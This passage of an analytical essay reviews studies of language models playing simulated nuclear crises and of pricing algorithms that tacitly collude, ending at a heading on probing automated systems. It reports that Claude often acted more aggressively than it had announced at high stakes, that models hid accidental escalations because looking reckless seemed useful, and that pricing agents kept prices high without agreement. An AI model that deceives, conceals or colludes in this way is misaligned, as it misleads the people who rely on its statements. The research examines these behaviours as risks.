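In *Shall we play a game?* (February 2026), Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

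The two sides are fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more warheads and the other has the larger army. On each turn, each model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and chooses its actual move, which can be different. Both sides move at once, so neither sees the other's choice until the turn is over.

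Each side chooses from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Returning to the starting positions scores 0 and all-out conventional war scores 100. The nuclear options begin at 125, with a state announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons. A battlefield nuclear strike scores 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. Territory moves towards whichever side chose the higher option, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two choices, and a territorial lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

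Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won.

### Good forecasts until the decisive turn

Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne presents these as results for the open-ended games. However, they are based on about 650 forecasts, roughly two per turn for the whole tournament, so they probably cover the games with deadlines as well.

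An 85-point error matters more low on the escalation ladder than high on it. A formal diplomatic protest is 77 points below a full-scale ground assault, while a battlefield strike is more than 85 points below the next rung. A more informative measure is the share of forecasts that came within 50 points of the actual move, which was 66% for Claude, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

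GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, by an average of 43 points, while Gemini tended to predict more aggression, by an average of 55. Claude's predictions had almost no overall bias.

The worst forecasting errors came in games with deadlines. In one, Claude was a point short of outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and forecast that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a demonstration (250 points). GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won. In another game, after GPT-5.2 had behaved cautiously for 18 turns, Gemini forecast that it would make an all-out conventional effort (100). GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725). Before another such defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast a milder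 move.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. Game theory partly explains this. If both sides know which turn is the last, nobody can punish what happens on it, so threats of later retaliation stop working. The forecasters knew the deadline too, but they kept extrapolating from the opponent's record when they should have considered what it now stood to gain.

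*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in a simpler setting, a repeated game of mutual suspicion played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and models from Anthropic and Google. When the agents knew when the game would end, both sides were more likely to escalate at once. Letting them communicate reduced mutual first strikes. Both effects appeared within each model, even though some models were far more warlike than others to begin with.

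The last-turn explanation doesn't cover everything, because half of Payne's games with deadlines finished more than two turns early. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, such as an enemy preparing a massive nuclear strike or plotting to overthrow the government, so the tournament's results don't separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. Real ultimatums have deadlines too, but retaliation remains possible after they pass.

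### A pattern nobody used

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Higher up the escalation ladder, it usually did more than it had announced, in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500. Opponents could see the last five turns of announcements and actions side by side, and a separate record showed them the worst betrayals for longer. They still rated Claude's announcements as highly credible 51% of the time and as not credible only 8% of the time.

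An opponent that averaged Claude's whole record would have reached the same rating, because most of that record came from low-stakes turns. To predict Claude, the opponent needed to look at how Claude had behaved at the current level of danger. A model that predicts an adversary from its peacetime conduct could be wrong in the same way on a much larger scale.

Part of the pattern may come from how Payne measured it. He counted an action as matching if it fell within 50 points of the announcement. In the conventional part of the ladder, a model can climb four or five rungs and stay within 50 points, while around the nuclear threshold a single rung is 100 points. So going one rung further than announced counts as honesty in a border skirmish but as deception in a nuclear crisis. The game's built-in accidents, which pushed some moves upwards, may explain a little more. The difference between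 3% at low stakes and 70% in the middle is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the percentages are rough.

### Did the threats deter?

Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions that the other side had a chance to answer. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, but after only 18% of those that were battlefield nuclear strikes or more severe. A second count, broken down by model, puts the rate for these severe actions at 14% (4 of 28 turns), so the result at this level rests on very few cases. After explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), opponents de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time (77 of 285), about as often as after nuclear-level actions overall.

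These results give little support to the hope that nuclear threats between machines would calm a crisis, but they don't quite measure deterrence. The study counted a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed where it was, as well as if it escalated. Making an opponent step back is compellence, which strategists have long considered harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat succeeds when the opponent doesn't escalate, so counting only retreats misses those successes. The study also doesn't compare these results with how often models stepped down when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10% on ordinary turns would mean the threats had some effect, while 40% would mean they did harm.

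No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

The clearest evidence on deterrence comes from GPT-5.2's open-ended games, where its reputation for restraint encouraged opponents to attack. They rated it highly reliable because it did what it said it would do, which was usually something cautious. It held more nuclear power than its opponents, but this made no difference. The result fits the basic deterrence game well, because a defender can be perfectly honest while its chance of retaliating stays below the 29% needed to deter. However, the scoring exaggerates the penalty for restraint, because a side automatically lost territory when it chose a lower escalation rung than its opponent.

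### What happened in 95% of the games

The figure from the tournament that the press reported most was 95%, but sources disagree on what it measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 scenarios. The university's own announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling, meaning that both sides at least announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and adds that actual use was less common. But the same announcement quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved battlefield nuclear use.

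The tournament had 42 sides, two per game. The model signalled at the nuclear level at least once on 41 of them and used a battlefield nuclear weapon or something worse on 32: 12 of Claude's 14 sides, 11 of Gemini's and 9 of GPT-5.2's. If at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, as the quotation implies, then both sides did in only 12. The fair comparison is therefore that both sides signalled in 95% of games and both used nuclear weapons in about 57%. The one game in which neither side used a nuclear weapon appears to be GPT-5.2's game against itself.

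A figure per game also sounds more alarming than a figure per decision. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that battlefield nuclear use or worse made up at most 11% of any model's actions. An average game contained about 31 moves, and if each had an independent 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of games would include at least one. Nuclear use in 95% of games is therefore compatible with nuclear use in a small share of moves. The small share is still not reassuring, because a real crisis also consists of many decisions and one strike would be a catastrophe.

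Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's accident rule raised GPT-5.2's move to the top rung, from 950 in one case and 725 in the other. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally climbing one to three rungs. The LessWrong critique objects that accidents could only escalate and that the published totals mix them with the models' own decisions. This seriously weakens any ranking of which model is most dangerous.

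There were 46 accidents across 18 games, and only the side that suffered one knew it was unintended. The game prompted models to consider telling the opponent, which could have limited the damage, but no model ever did, sometimes because it concluded in its private reasoning that looking reckless was an advantage. Opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Unexplained accidents weaken deterrence just as false alarms do in the basic game.

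### One game per model on credibility

The study claims that escalation speeds up when each side believes the other's threats, because both then attack with confidence. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Game | Credibility ratings | First nuclear-level action | Length | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns | Rising power against declining power |
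| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Test of alliance leadership |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Race for resources, with a deadline |

Claude's game fits the claim, but the other two don't. The GPT-5.2 pair trusted each other's statements as much as the Claude pair did, and its game ran to the 40-turn limit without a nuclear strike. The Gemini pair trusted each other least and reached the nuclear level first. The three games also used different scenarios, one of them with a deadline, so even if all three had fit the claim, it would have been hard to attribute the results to credibility.

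The claim has a sound theoretical basis. A more believable threat to strike first makes war more likely in the surprise-attack game, while a more believable threat to retaliate makes it less likely in the basic deterrence game. But one seven-turn game is not enough to establish whether language models confuse the two kinds of threat.

### Does the escalation come from the models or from the game?

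Payne's war game gave the models several reasons to escalate. Its rules awarded territory to the side that escalated further, and they discounted threats against cities until one side had used a battlefield weapon. One scenario stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. Another advised that "all options must be considered". One leader's briefing described him as unpredictable and willing to take risks, which makes it less surprising that Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a tool.

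*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) directly tested the influence of such rules, though on a very small scale. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. Without set goals, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one side, Red, received new battlefield nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and carried out no demonstrations. The game went nuclear after Red was then given an explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

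League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. But they ran each case only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They also report a competing explanation from the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts that contain much more about deterrence theory and coercive strategy than about backing down. To separate the explanations, League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying only the goals and the form of the moves.

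The tournament suggests that rules and models both matter. In the open-ended games, Claude's average move scored 187 and GPT-5.2's scored 78 under identical rules, so the rules cannot explain the difference. But the same GPT-5.2 model averaged 200 when the scenarios changed. If this is right, a government trying to predict how a rival's system would behave would need to know both which model it runs on and what goals its owners had written into it.

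League and Dawson noticed another problem in a set of Napoleonic games, in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the board. A model that repeats history will look like a competent strategist until a crisis differs from those in its training data. The states in Payne's games resemble the Cold War rivals closely enough that some of his models' fluent statements about credibility may also be repeated from training data.

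### Newer models and other tests

By autumn 2026, newer versions had replaced all three of Payne's models, and later studies used different games instead of rerunning his. *Age of LLM* (2026) comes closest to testing newer systems. Its players included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a one-on-one strategy game where each side sees only part of the map. Under the later versions of the rules, 78% of matches ended up nuclear. The researchers first called this a failure of deterrence, then withdrew that description because the result was largely mechanical. Most models had settled on the same plan of building a uranium economy, a missile silo and a scout, then launching when ready. No losing model launched to pre-empt a possible enemy strike, even when it had a working silo. This is weak evidence against the fear that machines will rush to fire first, although a launch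 that missed also ended the game, so waiting could simply have been good play.

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has no opponent. In this joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

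Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of crisis answers recommended a nuclear option. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, although its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used nuclear weapons for most of the sides it played in Payne's tournament. The two results are not directly comparable, because models in the benchmark answer a single question, gain no territory by escalating further, and face no rival who might strike next. Still, the contrast is evidence that language models do not have a fixed tendency to choose nuclear strikes.

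The models' answers were also unstable, which is more troubling for deterrence. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13%. The models are in effect playing a mixed strategy that nobody designed, with probabilities their owners don't know. A rival that sees one response learns little about what the next will be, and the owner knows hardly more.

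Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. This gap could reflect bias or a fair reading of how these governments behave, and the benchmark can't show which. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

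### People playing with AI-enabled forces

The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices were too sensitive to changes in the scenario.

In other games, people make the decisions. RAND's 2020 study simulated a crisis in East Asia in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. Sacks later gave a theoretical account of this use of autonomy as a commitment. The systems' speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended. In a later CSIS game, experienced national-security professionals responded to a crisis with a nuclear rival. CSIS varied what they knew about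 the rival's use of AI, but their estimates of the risk of escalation did not differ significantly.

Both findings can be true, because RAND's players experienced the consequences of machine speed during the game, while the CSIS players were reacting to information about a rival. Neither finding is conclusive. League and Dawson argue that most war games are run too few times, with too many uncontrolled variables, to support statistical claims. An effect that isn't statistically significant in such a game could still be large enough to matter.

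Human players know that they are in a game, but the difference between a game and a crisis is less clear for a language model. The model has no body or family to lose in either case, so its restraint depends on its training and instructions. A prompt that sounds like fiction may weaken that restraint, and engineers cannot rule this out by testing the model only with fictional prompts.

### Advising is a different job

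In Payne's war games, the models chose every move, though he notes that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. Such software is more likely to be used to assess the other side and draft options, and a person can ignore its assessments or its options.

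This makes the models' nuclear moves the least transferable part of the tournament. Their forecasts are more transferable, because a government would ask an adviser to predict its opponent's moves. An adviser that forecast as well as Claude would have been close to right on two out of three turns, and its leader might have come to trust it well before turn 11. Whether the leader would then have overruled it depends on how people treat advice from a system that has usually been right. League and Dawson argue that war games should study that too, with mixed teams of people and AI as players.

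## Do pricing algorithms show that machines can deter each other without an agreement?

Payne's war games had no real stakes, but shops, airlines and petrol stations use software every day to set prices against rivals' software. Economists have simulated these markets for millions of rounds. Their main worry is tacit collusion, in which competing firms keep prices high without any agreement or communication. A firm that could win customers by undercutting its rivals, but doesn't because it expects a price war, is being deterred.

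High prices alone don't prove that pricing algorithms are deterring each other. The formulas that drove a textbook's price above $23 million contained no threat, and a seller may also keep its price high because it has never discovered that a cut would raise its profit. Economists therefore usually reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. To find out whether software is colluding, researchers have to see what happens when one seller cuts its price.

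### How patient a seller has to be

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 in that round, but its rival then cuts its own price permanently and each earns 5 per round from then on. Whether undercutting is more profitable overall depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the weight a seller gives to next round's profit compared with this round's. With a *δ* of 0.9, a profit of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after.

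Holding back forever is worth 10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − *δ*).

Undercutting is worth 15 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Holding back is at least as good as undercutting when 10 ≥ 15 × (1 − *δ*) + 5*δ*, which requires *δ* ≥ 0.5. When *δ* is 0.6, holding back is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 22.5. When *δ* is 0.4, holding back is worth 16.7 and undercutting is worth 18.3, so the high prices do not last.

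The threshold equals the one-round gain from undercutting (5) divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each round of the price war (also 5). The same formula gave 2/7 in the basic deterrence game, where the threshold was for the probability of retaliation instead of patience. The threat is more credible here because a seller whose rival has permanently cut its price earns more by cutting too, whereas the defender in the basic game would rather yield than retaliate. The seller therefore needs no commitment to carry out the threat, although both sellers would gain by ending the price war together.

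Deterrence requires more patience when punishment is shorter or slower. If the price war lasts only two rounds, *δ* has to be at least 0.62. A one-round war never deters, because losing 5 later doesn't outweigh gaining 5 now. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the undercutting, *δ* has to be at least 0.71 even when the price war is permanent.

### A price war that nobody programmed

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at such an arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple learning method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Their programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run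 profit from setting that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (this round's profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* was 0.95. The last term lets a program learn about retaliation. If the rival tends to price low in the round after the program does, the program's estimate for the low price falls. The programs set prices at random at first and experiment less over time. They receive no information about how customers behave or that punishment is possible.

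The simulated market has two identical sellers with costs of 1 per unit, and customers who favour the cheaper product but don't all switch to it. If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. A seller earns roughly 0.34 for restraint, 0.41 for undercutting and 0.22 under punishment, in place of the 10, 15 and 5 in the example. The *δ* needed to sustain restraint is about 0.4, well below the programs' 0.95.

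Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions took 850,000 rounds on average with mid-range learning parameters. In the main experiment, the programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To test for punishment, Calvano and his co-authors took a pair of trained programs at their settled prices and forced one to cut its price for a single round, choosing the cut that was most profitable in the short run. From the next round on, both programs followed their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. From a settled price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced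 cut, and the other program lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

Other results fit the theory. When the researchers lowered *δ* to 0.35, below the level at which punishment can sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, gained little. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this pattern, but a mere drift back to the resting point would not.

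The programs never learned to respond to a price cut with a permanent price war like the one in the example. While both were still experimenting, one would eventually have cut its price by chance and both would have been stuck at low prices, so only forgiving strategies could last through the learning period.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Real petrol stations are harder to study, because researchers can't force one to cut its price and usually don't know what software it runs. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the German retail market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices, and most of these changes happened around that time. Stations that adopted the software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study used adoption decisions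 at the brands' headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

Margins rose after adoption only where a station had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose if both did. An earlier working paper listed under Assad's name estimated that rise at 28%. In the published version, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three had adopted.

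This is what one would expect if software-run stations restrained each other, since a single adopter would face a rival that doesn't respond in the same way. The study measured margins, though, and could not observe how a station would have responded to a price cut. A shared supplier is a simpler possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier may end up at similar prices because the same company designed both pricing rules, even if neither station deters the other.

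The timing doesn't match the simulations either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that German stations changed their prices about once an hour and that margins took a couple of years to rise. At one round an hour, the simulations' 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. If the stations' programs did learn to punish, they learned it differently from Calvano's programs.

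### Freezing the programs and swapping partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso challenged the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market and got the same high prices. They then switched learning off and examined the learned tables. Forcing one program to cut its price gave the familiar result, with the rival retaliating, prices recovering, and the cheater losing money in 92% of pairs.

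But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level instead, the rival cut its price in much the same way in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The programs were reacting to any departure from the settled prices, including a friendly one. Undercutters are still punished, so this doesn't rule out deterrence, but it removes the reassurance that deterrence also needs. A system that behaved like this in a crisis would respond to a rival's withdrawal as if it were an attack.

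Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also explain why prices almost always recover. Once both tables are frozen, each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one, so any sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of pairs there was only one repeating pattern, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and his colleagues had noticed the same property in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. But pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The random pairs took almost three times as long. Recovery is therefore weak evidence of a strategy, although training does make it faster.

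The most damaging test for the deterrence reading used a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, and then priced low forever. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut this rival within four rounds and never went back to cooperating; nothing in their tables represented its threat to punish them.

The auditors also calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each frozen partner. The original test had used a one-round price cut followed by a return to normal. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own behaviour. Calvano's team had concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain almost nothing from their trained programs, whose average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both figures can be right, because they understand the earlier one to cover only single departures from the settled prices.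 A longer plan can start with a step that loses money and recover the loss later from the rival's predictable reactions. The training also differed between the two studies. When the auditors trained five pairs to Calvano's stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, which is still large but rests on very few pairs.

Finally, they matched programs with partners from other training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both programs had settled on the same price with their original partners. Calvano's team had run a similar test with learning left on, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering over tens of thousands of rounds.

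Retaliation had some effect in the audit, since a one-round price cut lost money. But the audit shows that the programs' restraint depended on a habit formed with one partner, and that a competitor able to calculate would have found a profitable way to break it. In the terms of the basic deterrence game, the attacker held back without ever having estimated *r*.

### When a better learner sets the prices

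Q-learning is an old and slow method, so its failures may not apply to newer software. Frick replaced it with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks. One network estimates how good each price is, and another chooses the price. What a program learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, so these programs learn much faster. They reached high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years at one round an hour.

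The two programs' profits averaged about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level over 100 runs, ranging from 10% to 60%. When Frick forced one program to cut its price for one round, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases the rival punished the cut for about one round, and the two programs then raised their prices together in small steps. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83% were also unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds.

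The 36% is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems, because 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller near the competitive price gains little by undercutting, so a cut there can fail without any punishment. Some pairs provide better evidence because they kept their prices high and also had a punishing response, which Frick's tests show directly. Profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but Frick averages a single round's gain over 100 rounds, which makes it look smaller.

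Frick's result and the October audit are compatible. Frick did not search for the best long-run plan or match the programs with new partners, and lists re-matching as future work. A reasonable reading of the two studies is that learning programs develop real punishments in some runs but not in many others, and that nobody has yet shown such a punishment persisting after a change of partner.

### Being deterred and being able to deter

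Language models have already learned about price wars from their training text, so they could in principle skip the long learning period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Prices rose well above the competitive level, although the instructions did not mention collusion. When the researchers added a worry about price wars to a model's notes and re-ran the game from that point, the model set higher prices. This looks like fear of retaliation, but the researchers had added the worry themselves, and no rival had to retaliate for it to have an effect.

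The effect depended on the wording of the prompt. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Few runs came near the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues also reported that each seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same correlation in a model told to optimize only for the current round. Such a seller has no reason to punish its rival, but it still follows the rival's price down because its own best price falls when the rival's does.

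Tran and Yu therefore copied running markets, including the random numbers that determined what each model would do next. They forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, then compared how the rival behaved in the copy and in the original. They used this method to test small language models they had trained with rewards for profit.

What the models learned depended on their training opponent. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rival completely. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, and models trained against a rival that regularly cheated learned to match its cuts. The researchers then paired each of the last two kinds with a copy of itself:

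| Opponent in training | Profit relative to competitive level | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheater's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the model's last price | 1.50 times | None | Gains 0.39 of a round's competitive profit |
| Cheated regularly | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | Loses 0.18 of a round's competitive profit |

The two pairs of models charge the same prices and earn nearly the same profits, but only one pair could stop a cheater. The models in the other pair had learned to be deterred by an opponent that retaliated, but their training had not taught them to retaliate. An observer who saw only the prices charged when no one cheats could not tell the pairs apart.

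Even the pair that could punish price cuts did so weakly. The table shows its first training run, and only four of nine runs produced a pair that enforced high prices. In re-runs, the punishment left cuts of up to 5% profitable but made cuts of 20% lose money.

Tran and Yu also tested thirteen language models given instructions but no training for the task, and ran nine setups of them as sellers. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of theirs but never started one. In Payne's war games, by contrast, Claude often did more than it had announced. In both cases, a rival that relied on the models' statements would have estimated *r* wrongly.

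### Sellers that don't match

Every pair so far has been two copies of one program or two programs of the same type. Rival states would probably build systems that differ from each other's. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and changed one feature of the pair at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
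|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| A patient and an impatient model | 10% |
| One model with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

The repeated game explains the result for unequal patience. With profits of 10, 15 and 5, a seller with a *δ* of 0.3 undercuts however patient its rival is, and a rival that knows this has little reason to keep its own price high. The result for unequal data has a similar explanation, because a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see. Pairing a language model with Q-learning disrupted coordination the most. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which relies on a table of past profits, could not interpret the language model's price signals.

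The difference in size hardly mattered, although those pairs took longer to settle. The larger model set a price and the smaller one followed.

Mixing language models from different companies may not matter much either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek into markets with four sellers. Over 20 runs of each combination, the mixed markets were on average no less profitable than the markets with a single model, although the one combination with all four models was less profitable. No market settled when at least two of its sellers used OpenAI's model.

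In Lee's mixed markets, the model that set the highest prices, Google's Gemini, responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. High prices lasted partly because Gemini usually didn't respond to being undercut. This can't be a model for deterrence between states, because a state that tolerated repeated small attacks to preserve the general peace would bear the losses.

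### What carries over to military rivals

Pricing programs show that software can forgo a profitable action because of how other software would respond, without any agreement between them. This restraint is much less common and less robust than the programs' high prices suggest. Three features of markets also make restraint easier there than between armed rivals.

A pricing program can try a price cut thousands of times, losing a little profit each time, and so learn from experience that cuts provoke price wars. No state can learn about nuclear retaliation this way. Repetition also gives each side a reason for restraint, because *δ* has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If the contest has a 60% chance of ending after this round, even a perfectly patient side has a *δ* of only 0.4, and undercutting is more profitable in the example.

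A successful first strike makes this worse, because it can remove the other side's ability to punish. If the undercutter has a 50% chance of escaping the price war entirely, the required *δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With an 80% chance, it rises to 0.83. This result, like that of the surprise-attack game, favours forces that can survive an attack.

Some military contests do resemble a market. Rivals intercept each other's aircraft, patrol near disputed islands and break into each other's networks hundreds of times a year, usually without lasting damage. Automated systems could plausibly learn restraint there. Assuming that this restraint holds in a serious crisis would be risky, because Claude behaved very differently at low and high stakes in Payne's games.

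Calvano's programs also observed every price exactly. This is realistic for Amazon sellers, whose software can look up a competitor's price at any time, but a state often can't tell who broke into its network or whether a rival's exercise is preparation for an attack. Delayed detection alone raises the patience needed for deterrence, as the two-round example shows, and false alarms weaken the threat, as they do in the basic deterrence game.

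Calvano's pairs of pricing programs trained together for hundreds of thousands of rounds before being tested, while two rival states' systems would probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation. The closest evidence on such a first meeting is discouraging: prices collapsed when programs were re-matched with new partners. Language models do better with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, but few of them punish. Letting the programs keep learning after they meet could rebuild restraint, as it partly did in Calvano's experiments, or it could disrupt a pattern that had already settled. If each side could run the other's software before acting, those runs might replace some of the missing rounds.

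Militaries usually train software against copies of itself or against scripted opponents, because the real opponent isn't available. Tran and Yu's results suggest that this training could produce a system that ignores its rival, or one that can be deterred but can't deter.

A price war is also a much easier threat to carry out than nuclear retaliation, because a seller whose rival has cut its price usually limits its losses by cutting too. In the basic deterrence game, a defender that retaliates only adds to its losses.

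One part of Tran and Yu's experiment tested a costly response of this kind. The rival that cheated would stop for ten rounds if the model punished it with a price well below the competitive level. Starting this price war early in the game would have earned more than matching the rival's cuts, but no language model learned to do it by itself. In about 40,000 responses to cheating, each training run of the main model tried the price war only 5 to 23 times, too few for the model to learn that it was profitable. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

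When the researchers forced the price war into one in ten of the main model's responses during training, the model learned it in every run. But in three of the four runs, the trained models used it only in situations like the ones where the researchers had forced it. When two copies played each other, they settled at a different price from the one used in training, and at that price a 10% cut was profitable again. A government that trained a system to retaliate would face the same problem, and it could easily test the system only in situations it had already thought of.

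## What can a rival learn by probing an automated system in peacetime?

The owners of a military system can test it only in situations they have thought of, but a rival can test it in others by provoking it. Probing means staging small provocations to see how the other side's fielded system reacts. The United States did this to Soviet air defences for decades, and declassified records and memoirs describe it in unusual detail. People ran those defences, so the history is good evidence of what probing can reveal and what losses it can bring. Arithmetic is mostly enough to estimate how much easier software would be to map.

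### What the Cold War flights found

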